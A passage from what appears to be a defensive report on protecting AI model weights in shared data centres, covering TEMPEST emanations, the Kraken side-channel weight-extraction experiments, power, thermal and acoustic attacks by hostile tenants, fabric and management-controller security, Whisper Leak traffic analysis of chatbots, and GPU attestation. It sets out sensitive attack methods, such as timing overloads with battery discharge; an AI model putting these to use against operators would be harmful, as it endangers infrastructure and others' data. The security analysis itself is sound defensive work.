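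The current causes the other signals. Changes in it produce radio waves and shift the supply voltage. It also heats the equipment, and the fans that remove the heat make noise. Radio waves follow the data almost instantly, but heat and fan noise lag well behind, so they mostly show how heavily a machine is loaded.

Emanations, unlike covert channels, are unintentional, though the same physical effect can serve as either. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) demonstrated both using processor heat. Two colluding programs on one processor communicated through a covert heat channel, and the heat that reached a neighbouring core also revealed the identity of some programs that were not colluding. Keeping malicious programs out doesn't stop emanations, since the developer's own legitimate software produces them.

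### How TEMPEST began

The US government has known about the problem since the Second World War. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, describes how it was discovered. The army and navy were enciphering teletype messages with a Bell Telephone machine, the 131-B2 mixer. During a test at a Bell laboratory, a researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab spiked each time the mixer advanced. He found he could read the original message from the spikes.

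The army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away from it. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

Bell proposed shielding the machine in metal, filtering stray signals out of its power and signal lines, and masking its signals among others. Bell built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and kept operators from the controls. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each centre.

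After the war, the problem was largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Signals intelligence stations then had to control a zone of 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once to mask the signals, or get a waiver. NSA admits the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain, and nobody had evidence that interception was impractical beyond it.

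The history also includes a possible case of a hostile neighbour. In 1962, an officer inspecting the zone around a small American cipher centre in Japan found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street, about a hundred feet away. The hospital was a legitimate neighbour, controlled by the Japanese government. Most of the television aerials on its roof pointed towards Tokyo, but one pointed at the cipher centre. The hidden antenna was gone by the next day. NSA doesn't establish who installed it or whether it picked up anything useful.

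TEMPEST was the NSA's cover name for the problem, and it now also refers to the study and control of such signals. *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), says that much of the subject is still classified, including the technical specifications for protection. Private developers therefore have to plan from academic experiments and old history.

### Correlation analysis

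Reading a teletypewriter from its spikes is fairly easy because each character produces a distinctive signal. A model's weights are much harder to read because each calculation changes the current only slightly, and thousands of others happen at the same moment. Correlation analysis gets around this by testing guesses about the weights against many measurements.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input and writes the result to an empty register. The attacker guesses the weight, calculates how many bits should change for each input, and compares these predictions with the measured signal. In the following made-up example, the secret weight is 3.

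| Known input | Bits changed if the weight is 3 | Bits changed if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 1.9 |

The correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.98 for the guess of 3 and −0.40 for the guess of 5, so the attacker keeps 3. Real signals are far noisier, and the correct guess may stand out only slightly. The number of measurements needed then grows roughly as 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation for the correct guess, so halving the correlation means collecting about four times as much data.

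The method works only if the attacker knows the inputs and the weight stays the same throughout. A neighbour who listens to a training run usually meets neither condition, because the training data is secret and the weights change at every step. A finished model is an easier target, especially for an attacker who can send it questions.

### The Kraken experiments

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used correlation analysis to extract weights from NVIDIA GPUs, first with a probe almost touching the chip and then with an antenna up to a metre away.

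The close-range target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. It ran a two-layer network, and the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, each 8 bits long. They chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each result. The paper gives two different figures for the average number of recordings needed, 100,000 and 300,000. An earlier attack on a similar GPU took millions.

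Much of the improvement came from using the signals of calculations that run in parallel. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group use the same weight with different inputs. Earlier attackers had modelled one thread and treated the rest as noise. Horvath and colleagues added together the predicted signals of all the calculations that shared a weight. They also combined signals from different moments in the same run, and for one weight this cut the number of recordings needed to just over 10,000.

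The long-range experiment is more relevant to a shared building, because a neighbour on the next floor can't hold a probe over the chip. The target was an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card. It was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model with about a billion parameters. The antenna was 100 centimetres from the chip, with a glass panel in between. The researchers recorded each of 4,000 different inputs 500 times, for a total of 2 million recordings, and averaged the repeats to reduce noise.

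Each result in this model depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed they knew seven and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. They did this in three parts of the model's first layer, and the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. That is far better than chance, so the signal carries information about the weights. But the attack fully succeeded for only one of the three weights, even with the other seven in each group assumed known.

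Without that help, the researchers estimate that each weight would take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses. The attacker would also have to hold the other seven products constant, which is hard in a language model because such models convert text into fixed lists of numbers. Horvath and colleagues suggest that this might require firing a laser at the chip, which would rule out working from a distance.

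For a model with a trillion weights, the attacker would need up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses and would have to check each one against thousands of measurements. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. So the theft could need hundreds of times as much computing as the training, unless somebody finds a better method. Storing each weight in 8 bits would cut the guesses about twentyfold, but the theft would still not be worthwhile.

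The more plausible target is a public model that a company has adapted by training a small set of extra weights, since a thief needs to steal only those weights. Even so, Horvath and colleagues say the long-range attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

### What distance buys

The long-range result allows a rough estimate of how much harder the attack gets further away. Suppose that the signal's amplitude falls in proportion to distance and that the noise stays constant. The correlation then falls in proportion to distance too, and since the number of measurements grows as 1/ρ²,

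N(d) = N(1 m) × d²,

where d is the distance in metres. At 30 metres, the attacker needs 900 times as many recordings as at 1 metre. The table applies this to Kraken's 2 million recordings and assumes, generously, that the attacker can make 100 useful recordings per second.

| Antenna position | Recordings | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2 million | 6 hours |
| 5 metres | 50 million | 6 days |
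| 30 metres | 1.8 billion | 7 months |
| 100 metres | 20 billion | 6 years |

These figures are rough estimates that nobody has checked by measurement. They cover only collecting data for the easier problem, where seven in eight weights are already known. An attacker can use one set of recordings for many weights, so the collection time doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size, though the computing does.

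In a hall with thousands of accelerators, the estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The other chips radiate at similar frequencies, and once their signals make up most of the noise, doubling the number of interfering chips doubles the number of recordings needed. Racks, walls and floors also weaken the signal. Jaikaran and Benson similarly say that the many machines running at once in a cloud data centre mask each other's emanations.

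Other considerations favour the attacker. A large directional antenna collects more signal than the small one in the experiment. Accelerators that serve copies of one model use the same weights, so some of the emissions that seem to mask each other could instead provide extra information, as they did with the threads inside a single GPU. It is also uncertain where the signal begins to fall off in the simple way. Horvath and colleagues calculate that this should happen about a centimetre from the chip if only the chip is radiating, but they warn that other parts may be radiating too. If the whole 30-centimetre card acts as the antenna, the same formula puts the boundary at about 1.5 metres, beyond the furthest point they measured.

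Cables can also carry signals further than air does. NSA gives a range of half a mile or more for signals radiated through free space, and a mile or more for signals that leak onto power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, treats leakage onto cables as the more serious threat, including leakage onto the wires for building management systems. In a colocation building, those cables may run through another tenant's space, and who can reach them then matters more than their length.

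Stealing a frontier model's weights through the air from another floor looks unrealistic with any published method. This is less certain for an intelligence service with years of unpublished work, which is the kind of attacker SL5 has to withstand. Jaikaran and Benson observe that ordinary hacking usually gives attackers the data directly, so collecting emanations is worth the effort only in unusual circumstances. A well-defended site is one such circumstance, because hacking is harder there and listening leaves no trace on the machines.

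### Leaks that cost little

Timing and activity are much easier to read than weights. In the Kraken recordings, each token the model generated appeared as a separate burst of radiation, so anyone with the same equipment could count the tokens. The first token took longer than the rest. Running more requests together (a larger batch) lengthened the bursts, but not in proportion.

A model's structure is harder to recover than its activity but easier to recover than its weights. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that a single record of power use can show where one layer of a network ends and the next begins, whereas extracting weights requires statistical analysis of many records. Before Kraken, researchers had worked out the structure of image-recognition networks from radiation measured at a distance.

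A large training run should be especially easy to follow. Its accelerators work in sync, so the power draw of the whole cluster can rise and fall with each training step. A neighbour who sees this pattern could tell when a run starts, how long each step takes and how often the run fails. This would help a rival judge the developer's progress or choose the most damaging moment for sabotage, though it doesn't reveal the weights.

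Thousands of other machines don't hide this information if they are all working on the same job. The developer can smooth its power use with batteries or filler calculations, but both cost money, and the landlord can still read the monthly total from the electricity meter. It usually makes more sense to accept that neighbours will know when the cluster is busy and to keep the purpose of each run secret.

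### Reading a neighbour's load from shared utilities

Tenants who share power and cooling can measure each other's activity without an antenna. Researchers demonstrated three ways to do this in 2017 and 2018, using air, voltage and sound.

*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) found that some of the hot air leaving one tenant's servers recirculates and reaches another's. A tenant with temperature sensors can use it to estimate how much power the others are using. A short companion paper by the same researchers, *A First Look at Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, describes doing this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy readings. The signal is slow, and the attacker needs a model of how air moves through the room. Liquid cooling should weaken the signal, since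 pipes carry most of the heat away.

Voltage gives a faster signal. By Ohm's law, a current I through a cable with resistance R lowers the voltage by I × R. When tenants share a cable, each sees the voltage fall when another draws more power. With a resistance of 0.005 ohms, for instance, an extra 200 amperes lowers the voltage by 1 volt. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, tested this in a prototype data centre, and their estimates of the other tenants' power use correlated with the true values at above 0.90.

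Fan noise can reveal a server's power use, because servers run hotter when they draw more power and their fans speed up to cool them. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) separated the mixed noise of a server room well enough to detect many of the periods when other tenants were using a lot of power. But the method works only over short distances, nearby fans drown out distant ones, and a defender can disrupt it by adding noise.

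None of these methods exposes a model's weights. The researchers wanted to know when a shared power supply was close to its limit, to show how a tenant might overload it.

### Overloading a shared supply

Landlords often sell more power than their equipment can deliver, a practice called oversubscription, because tenants rarely all draw their maximum at the same time.

Suppose a power supply can deliver 1,000 kilowatts, and the landlord has sold 200 kilowatts to a hostile tenant and 1,000 to the other tenants. The hostile tenant normally uses 60 kilowatts. It waits until the others reach 900, then raises its own use to 200, which brings the total to 1,100, or 10 percent over capacity. No tenant has exceeded its contract, but a circuit breaker may trip if the landlord can't reduce the load in time.

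Timing the attack makes it cheaper and harder to notice, because a tenant running at full power all the time would pay for more electricity and attract attention. By timing its attacks with the voltage method, Islam and Ren's attacker could use 64 percent of the moments when an overload was possible. The acoustic method detected just over half of such moments. The landlord's safeguards might still sometimes prevent an outage. These results come from prototypes and simulations, so they don't show how often such an attack would cause an outage in a commercial building.

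Cooling has a similar weakness, and a power meter may not reveal it. *A First Look at Thermal Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2019) points out that landlords limit the power a tenant draws, while the cooling plant must remove the heat the tenant produces. Power and heat are normally almost equal, but a tenant can charge batteries inside its servers when demand is low and discharge them later. If it draws its permitted 100 kilowatts and takes another 50 from batteries, it produces 150 kilowatts of heat while the meter still shows 100. Ten minutes of this takes only about 8 kilowatt-hours of storage. The extra heat can exceed the cooling capacity and force other tenants' machines to shut down.

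An overload may also shut down the attacker's own equipment, but a rival with a few racks might well accept that to halt a competitor's entire training run. The victim loses all work since its last checkpoint and has to restart thousands of machines.

*Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), a review of this research, attributes much of the danger to oversubscription and aggressive cooling policies, and finds that existing methods of detecting abnormal temperatures don't reliably prevent it. Removing the shared limit is a better remedy. A developer can pay for power and cooling capacity that the landlord promises not to sell twice, with its own transformers, backup batteries, breakers, pipes and pumps. Separate power supplies also remove most of the voltage signal, but only if they stay separate well upstream of the tenants' halls. Where tenants have to share, the landlord should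 meter each tenant's heat output as well as its electricity use, and restrict large batteries inside racks.

### Shielding and filtering

Metal shielding reflects and absorbs radio waves. Engineers measure its effect in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB cuts the amplitude tenfold. By the same arithmetic as before, an attacker then needs 100 times as many recordings. A 60 dB shield cuts the amplitude a thousandfold, so an attacker 1 metre away would need as many recordings as one a kilometre away without a shield. Shielding therefore protects a tenant who can't move the walls much more than a few extra metres would.

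The shield has to be nearly continuous. The RTX 4090 signal in Kraken had a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, so a gap of several centimetres around a badly fitting door could let much of it through. Cooling air can pass through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes that blocks the radio waves. Every electrical cable needs a filter where it crosses the shield, or it will carry signals out. Optical fibre avoids this problem because it doesn't conduct electricity.

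The Signal Corps' objections to Bell's mixer also apply to AI racks. AI racks produce a great deal of heat, and technicians have to open them often. A shielded rack gives no protection while its door is open. A shielded room lets technicians work without breaking the barrier, but it costs more to build and doesn't protect against a device inside the room.

NSA found that even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone could usually spoil a recording of the machine, so the threat came mostly from microphones in the same room, often ones planted to overhear conversations. Ordinary acoustic tiles made eavesdropping easier because they reduced echoes. In an AI company, the conversations are probably worth more to an eavesdropper than the sound of the machines, so the rooms where researchers talk need soundproof walls more than the server halls do.

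Encryption can partly replace shielding. An antenna beside a cable carrying encrypted data picks up only encrypted data. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, because computing on encrypted data still takes much more processing than computing on decrypted data. Software can also split values into random parts or shuffle the order of calculations. Horvath and colleagues recommend such measures against close-range probes, because an attacker that close can get inside any shield.

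### How strict should the zones be?

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets strict requirements for controlling emanations but leaves some of the most expensive details open. It divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every system with network access to protected information, and Black Zones, which don't. A Red Zone needs radio shielding around its perimeter, dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can analyse its power lines, and soundproofed walls, floor and ceiling. It can't contain wireless devices. Machines that process the most sensitive models must also be in shielded racks that meet an NSA specification.

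The draft bases its emanation rules on *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), an American government standard. The standard describes how to test individual pieces of equipment in a laboratory, but it doesn't specify how much protection a building full of accelerators needs. The only contractors officially allowed to read it are cleared US citizens.

Thiergart and colleagues list how to classify the zones as an open question. The classification determines how close an eavesdropper could get, and therefore how weak the equipment's signals must be at that distance. NATO has three zones, and Test & Measurement Tips, a trade website, describes Zone 2 as providing 100 metres of open distance or the equivalent in walls and obstacles. Other open questions are whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, whether protected systems need a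 separate rack, room or building, and to what extent Red Zones must avoid sharing power, cooling and fire suppression.

A reasonable compromise would be to shield the machines that hold finished weights or encryption keys, and to leave room in the floor plan and cooling system for more shielded racks. Fully shielding tens of thousands of accelerators would be very expensive, and the evidence doesn't justify it, since no published experiment comes close to extracting a large model's weights through a wall. But shielding is difficult to add later, and an attack that is impractical in 2026 may improve during the building's life.

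In the leased halls, the developer can't have a 200-foot zone, because the rival's affiliate is directly overhead. If the affiliate's floor is 5 metres from the nearest accelerators, distance alone would add only days to the time needed to collect the data. The developer should place its most sensitive machines in shielded racks, away from the ceiling and shared walls, and hire a specialist to measure what escapes. The landlord would have to allow tests from the floor above, perhaps before the affiliate moves in. The developer should also trace every cable and pipe that leaves its halls, and get the landlord to state in writing how much power and cooling it has sold to everyone in the building.

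## Shared networks and management systems

The cables in a data centre also carry the developer's data, so a neighbour who can send packets to the developer's machines, or observe the packets they exchange, does not need an antenna.

### Traffic across the boundary and traffic inside it

Network engineers use "north-south" for traffic that enters or leaves a site, such as a customer's question to a model, and "east-west" for traffic between machines inside it, such as the corrections that accelerators pool at every training step.

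Ordinary network security concentrates on north-south traffic, which enters or leaves the network. A firewall at the entrance inspects each packet and drops the forbidden ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of the most widely used standards, argues that this approach fails in a training cluster because most of the traffic there is internal, and accelerator fabrics have no points where anyone could inspect or block it.

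A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model train in parallel, each on its own share of the data, and each correction takes up 2 bytes. To pool the corrections by the usual method, each copy sends about twice the full set, or 4 terabytes, at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the fabric carries

100 × 4 terabytes / 10 seconds = 40 terabytes per second.

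At 8 bits per parameter, the finished weights take up one terabyte. Copying them across the fabric would add only as much traffic as the cluster normally sends in a fortieth of a second, so a simple alarm on total volume would miss the theft. The copying would take 5 to 20 seconds over a single link, based on the speeds of 400 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second given in WWT's *Why network forensics needs a new architecture*.

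Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory. The machines' operating systems don't handle the individual transfers, so the data bypasses security software that runs on them.

Operators can still monitor a copy of the fabric's traffic. Niagara Networks' *Visibility Architecture for AI Data Centers* says that an inspection device in the path of the traffic would slow the training job. The company sells taps that instead copy the traffic, discard most of the contents and pass on the headers, which include the sender and receiver. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but headers should be quite useful in a training cluster, where the same machines exchange data in the same pattern for weeks and a new connection stands out. A tap can't stop a transfer, though, and 20 seconds leaves operators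 little time to react.

The Foundation's analysis assumes that one company owns the site and is its only tenant. In a shared building, the developer also has to keep other tenants' machines off its network fabric.

### Separating tenants on a fabric

A fabric separates two tenants if neither can send anything to the other's machines, whatever software it runs on its own. If R(A) is the set of machines that will receive tenant A's packets, directly or through another machine, and M(B) is the set of tenant B's machines, then

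R(A) ∩ M(B) = ∅ and R(B) ∩ M(A) = ∅.

Indirect routes matter because two tenants with no direct connection may use the same storage server, and an attacker who takes over that server can reach both. The definition also leaves out delays. Tenants who share switches can still slow each other down and learn something from the delays, much as they can on the links inside a server.

| Method | What keeps the tenants apart | What it relies on |
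|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks | Switches label each packet and deliver it only within the network on the label | The switches' settings, and everyone who can change them |
| Partitions | Each port has a list of partition keys, and the hardware drops packets without a matching key | The central program that hands out the keys |
| Encryption keys | Machines encrypt their packets, so nobody else can read or convincingly forge them | The secrecy of the keys and the hardware that stores them |
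| Separate switches | No cable joins the two networks | Accurate cabling records and control of the room |

Virtual networks are common on Ethernet, and partitions are common on InfiniBand, a type of network that many AI clusters use. Despite its name, a partition key is only a short membership number, sent unencrypted. Whoever controls the subnet manager, the program that assigns these numbers, can join any partition.

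Of the four methods, only encryption protects a packet's contents from a hostile switch, although the switch can still delay or drop the packet. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the accelerators that handle the most valuable models to encrypt everything they send each other, even over short links inside a rack.

Virtual networks, partitions and encryption are forms of logical separation, where tenants share equipment and settings or keys keep the tenants apart. A remote administrator can join two virtual networks by mistake with one command, and an attacker can join them for a minute and then restore the old settings. To join two physically separate networks, someone in the room has to connect a cable, which remains as evidence until somebody removes it.

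Separate cabling costs more and takes longer to change, and a single shared component can undo the separation. If two tenants have their own switches but the landlord configures both sets from one computer, that computer connects the two networks.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for both kinds of separation around their Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks where the most valuable models run. They haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A separate rack in a room that other people enter seems too little for a developer with a rival in the building, because anyone left alone in the room for a few minutes can add a cable.

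### Why the management network is so powerful

The baseboard management controller in each server has its own memory and software. It has power whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off.

When a server starts, its firmware checks the hardware and then loads the operating system from a disk. The controller can change this process, so an attacker who takes over the controller can start the server with his own software. The operating system can't prevent this because it isn't running yet, and security software that loads later has to rely on whatever ran before it. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* adds that traditional network controls offer little protection once an attacker has taken over a controller.

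An attacker with read-only access to the controller can still get measurements for each server. Guo and Tomlinson note that the controller collects temperature, power draw and fan speed, which researchers in shared buildings had to estimate from warm air and noise.

One compromise can spread because the controllers are so alike. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, has 1,250 controllers, and most of them probably run the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to affect most of the others. Operators also manage them from a few central machines that hold the passwords for the whole cluster, and they may put every controller on one network where each can contact the rest. If the operator fixes a flaw on 99 percent of the controllers, 12 or 13 remain vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one to start from. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems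 a "blast radius multiplier" for this reason.

### A flaw that attackers used

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a flaw in MegaRAC SPx, controller software made by AMI. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. An attacker on the network could disguise a request so that the controller skipped its password check. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

In June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in a management controller to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Eclypsium, it was the first flaw of this kind in the catalogue. CISA named no attackers or victims. The listing is good evidence that somebody attacks these controllers in practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked an AI cluster this way.

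The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* entry gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after the listing, to apply the manufacturer's fix or stop using the product. That is tight for firmware because AMI supplies its software to server makers, and each maker has to release an update for its own models before operators can install it, one server at a time.

Updates fix only known flaws, so the layout of the network matters at least as much. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class of systems that control all the others and need the strictest protection. The operator should give this network its own switches, let each controller communicate only with the central management machines, and set a different password on each controller. The operator should also close the internal connection between a server's operating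 system and its controller, because a customer who rents the whole server could otherwise use it to attack the controller without touching the management network.

Finished standards only partly help with this. In May, NIST (2026) completed a set of 60 tailored controls for scientific supercomputers, based on its moderate baseline. The Foundation thinks AI sites should start from the stricter high-impact baseline and adapt it to their fabrics and management networks.

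### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides what a packet contains, but an eavesdropper can still see when it travels, where it goes and how long it is. TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, adds a roughly constant amount C to each message:

length of encrypted message = length of original message + C.

Many chatbots send their answers one token at a time, so the lengths of the encrypted messages reveal the approximate lengths of the words.

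McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could use the sizes and timing of a model's encrypted answers to find out what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers took 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each wording 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and timing to pick out the money-laundering questions, keeping a fifth of the wordings out of the training data for the test.

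They scored the classifiers on both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms, with 100 percent as a perfect score. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. (The paper's text gives 98, but its results table doesn't support that.) The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did.

A harder problem for an eavesdropper is that the conversations he wants are rare. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering, the attacker could still find 5 to 20 percent of the targets on 17 models with no false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and it goes far beyond their data. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had served as tests and none had caused a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 1 in 3,900.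 At that rate, an attacker who found 20 percent of the targets would get two or three false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations and find an average of 0.2 targets, so only about 7 percent of the alarms would be correct. The leak is real, but the experiment is too small to show how well an attacker could use it for mass surveillance.

The researchers tried three remedies on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect.

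| Remedy | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models the researchers tested. Packet injection typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random padding since the researchers reported the problem to them. Sending packets of one size at a constant rate gives stronger protection, but it wastes capacity and can delay answers.

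McDonald and Bar Or tested only streamed answers, where a chatbot's packets vary with the words it writes. Their result doesn't carry over directly to training. In the simplest form of parallel training, the accelerators exchange the same number of corrections at every step, whatever the data contains. An eavesdropper who saw that each full set of corrections took 2 terabytes could guess that the model has a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, or two trillion at 1 byte. He could also time the steps and notice breakdowns, as he could from the power supply, but he wouldn't learn the weights or the training data.

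Some models complicate this because they send each piece of data to different accelerators depending on its content. The traffic pattern might then reveal a little about the data, though traffic from everything else in the same step would be mixed in.

The finding matters more for an evaluation, because testers question a finished model and may stream its answers. Someone watching the encrypted connection might then work out which kind of test is running. The easiest remedy is to send each answer whole, padded to a standard length, since automated tests rarely need streaming.

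### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power or space in one place may spread a training run over several buildings or cities. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Other developers can rent such connections. IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects* reports that the Korean carrier KT sells lines of up to 800 gigabits per second between AI data centres. At that speed, a line could carry the weights of the trillion-parameter model in 10 seconds.

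The fibre runs through ducts, manholes and equipment rooms that belong to carriers, cities and other landlords. Someone with access to one of these places can divert a little of the light, or insert a device that reads and alters the traffic. The developer can't guard hundreds of kilometres of cable, so it must assume that an eavesdropper has a copy of everything on the line.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two encryption devices in series at each end of the link, made by different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so an attacker has to defeat both. If each device has a 1 in 100 chance of a usable flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000.

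Independence is the weak point, because two manufacturers may use the same chip or the same software library. If the chance of a flaw in a shared part is only 1 in 1,000, the combined risk rises to

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011,

which is 11 times as high. A developer should therefore ask both suppliers what is inside their devices, and have different people look after the two sets of keys.

The second device also makes the link less reliable, since traffic has to stop if any device fails. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, a link with one device at each end is down for about 17 hours a year, and a link with two at each end is down for about 35. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices as an open question.

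They are also unsure whether even several encryptors in a row would stop the strongest states. Their draft bans direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, so large transfers go on encrypted disks. That would rule out most current ways of training one model in two places, because the sites have to exchange corrections far more often than a courier can travel. The draft mentions a daily exchange by disk as a speculative alternative. The rule is hard to justify against a commercial rival, but it makes more sense against an attacker who has recorded the traffic and can wait years for a flaw in the encryption.

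For shorter distances, the draft requires protected conduits around cables that carry an enclave's traffic outside the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual American rule for secure rooms requires them only for unencrypted traffic. A conduit makes it harder to tamper with the cable and easier to notice tampering, which encryption alone doesn't do. The developer can also fill a dedicated line with meaningless data whenever it has nothing to send. This hides the training run's traffic pattern and costs little, because the developer pays for the whole line anyway. Neither measure helps if somebody cuts the cable, so a site that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second line by another route.

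### Who owns the cables in the leased halls

In the invented example, the developer owns its servers, their controllers and the switches in its two halls, while the landlord owns almost everything between the halls.

| Part of the network | Owner | What the affiliate upstairs could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric switches and server controllers | Developer | Nothing, unless a cable or a shared machine connects them to its floor |
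| Ducts and trays between the two halls | Landlord | The cables themselves, if the route passes through shared shafts or corridors |
| Room where outside lines enter the building | Landlord | The developer's connections, while its own technicians work there |
| Network for cooling, power meters and door locks | Landlord | Readings from the developer's halls, and possibly the controls, if both floors are on it |

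The route between the halls is the most serious weakness. If the training cluster spans both halls, its fast internal traffic leaves the developer's space and crosses the landlord's. Links between cities have the same problem on a larger scale. The developer should encrypt this traffic and run the cables through a sealed conduit that its own staff inspect. If it can't encrypt at full speed, it should train the most valuable models in one hall and use the other for less sensitive work.

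The developer needs its own locked cabinet in the room where outside lines enter, and should encrypt all data before it reaches that room. The landlord's staff and the affiliate's technicians would then see only how much data passes and when.

The developer can't disconnect the building's control network, because the landlord has to monitor the cooling and some racks come with power strips that the landlord can read or switch off remotely. The developer should keep these devices off its own management network, so that an attacker who gets into the cooling system can't reach the servers from there. It should also ask the landlord to separate the two floors' controls, then test the separation by trying to reach one floor's controls from the other's. It should check the landlord's cable plan too, preferably by having a technician follow each cable to its far end.

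## Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption protects a model stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing uses hardware meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner during processing. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in which protected environment.

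### Three parties who distrust each other

Guo and Tomlinson's three-way trust dilemma, between users, model owners and operators, comes from NVIDIA, which sells hardware meant to resolve it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that users have to worry that either the model owner or the operator could misuse their data.

The proposed solution is to have everyone trust the chipmaker instead of each other. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating roles, so that a cloud company can run the chip, a company such as Intel can secure it, and the customer can keep control of the data.

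Confidential computing helps the model owner most. The user learns which program will receive the data, but that program can still leak data while running exactly as written. The operator gains least because it can no longer inspect tenants' code as it runs, although a virtual machine still limits what the code can reach. NVIDIA acknowledges that the technology doesn't fix flaws in applications or stop an operator from shutting down a job.

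### From a key in the chip to a decrypted model

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs do this. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced much of it together from patents, driver code and experiments on H100 GPUs. The sequence below combines their findings with NVIDIA's account of how a model owner releases a key.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses in each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Software can't change the key, and only a small security processor inside the GPU can read it.
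2. When the GPU starts, its firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on each further piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The server's main processor measures the software in the tenant's virtual machine.
3. The GPU combines its secret with firmware measurements to derive a signing key, and uses this key to sign a report with up to 64 measurements. The main processor signs a report of its own.
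4. A remote checking service follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's report to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, then checks the main processor's report in a similar way.
5. If everything matches, a key broker (a server that holds the model's decryption key) sends the key to the virtual machine. Until then, the weights are on the site only in encrypted form.
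6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The main processor encrypts everything the virtual machine keeps in the server's memory modules, and the virtual machine encrypts what it sends to the GPU. The newest GPUs also encrypt the NVLink traffic between them.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, but that memory is in the same package as the chip, and a hardware firewall blocks the rest of the server from accessing it.

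This sequence defends against an attacker who has taken over a server's management controller. The attacker can restart the server with their own software, but the measurements will not match the expected values, so the broker will not send the key.

### What the tenant still has to trust

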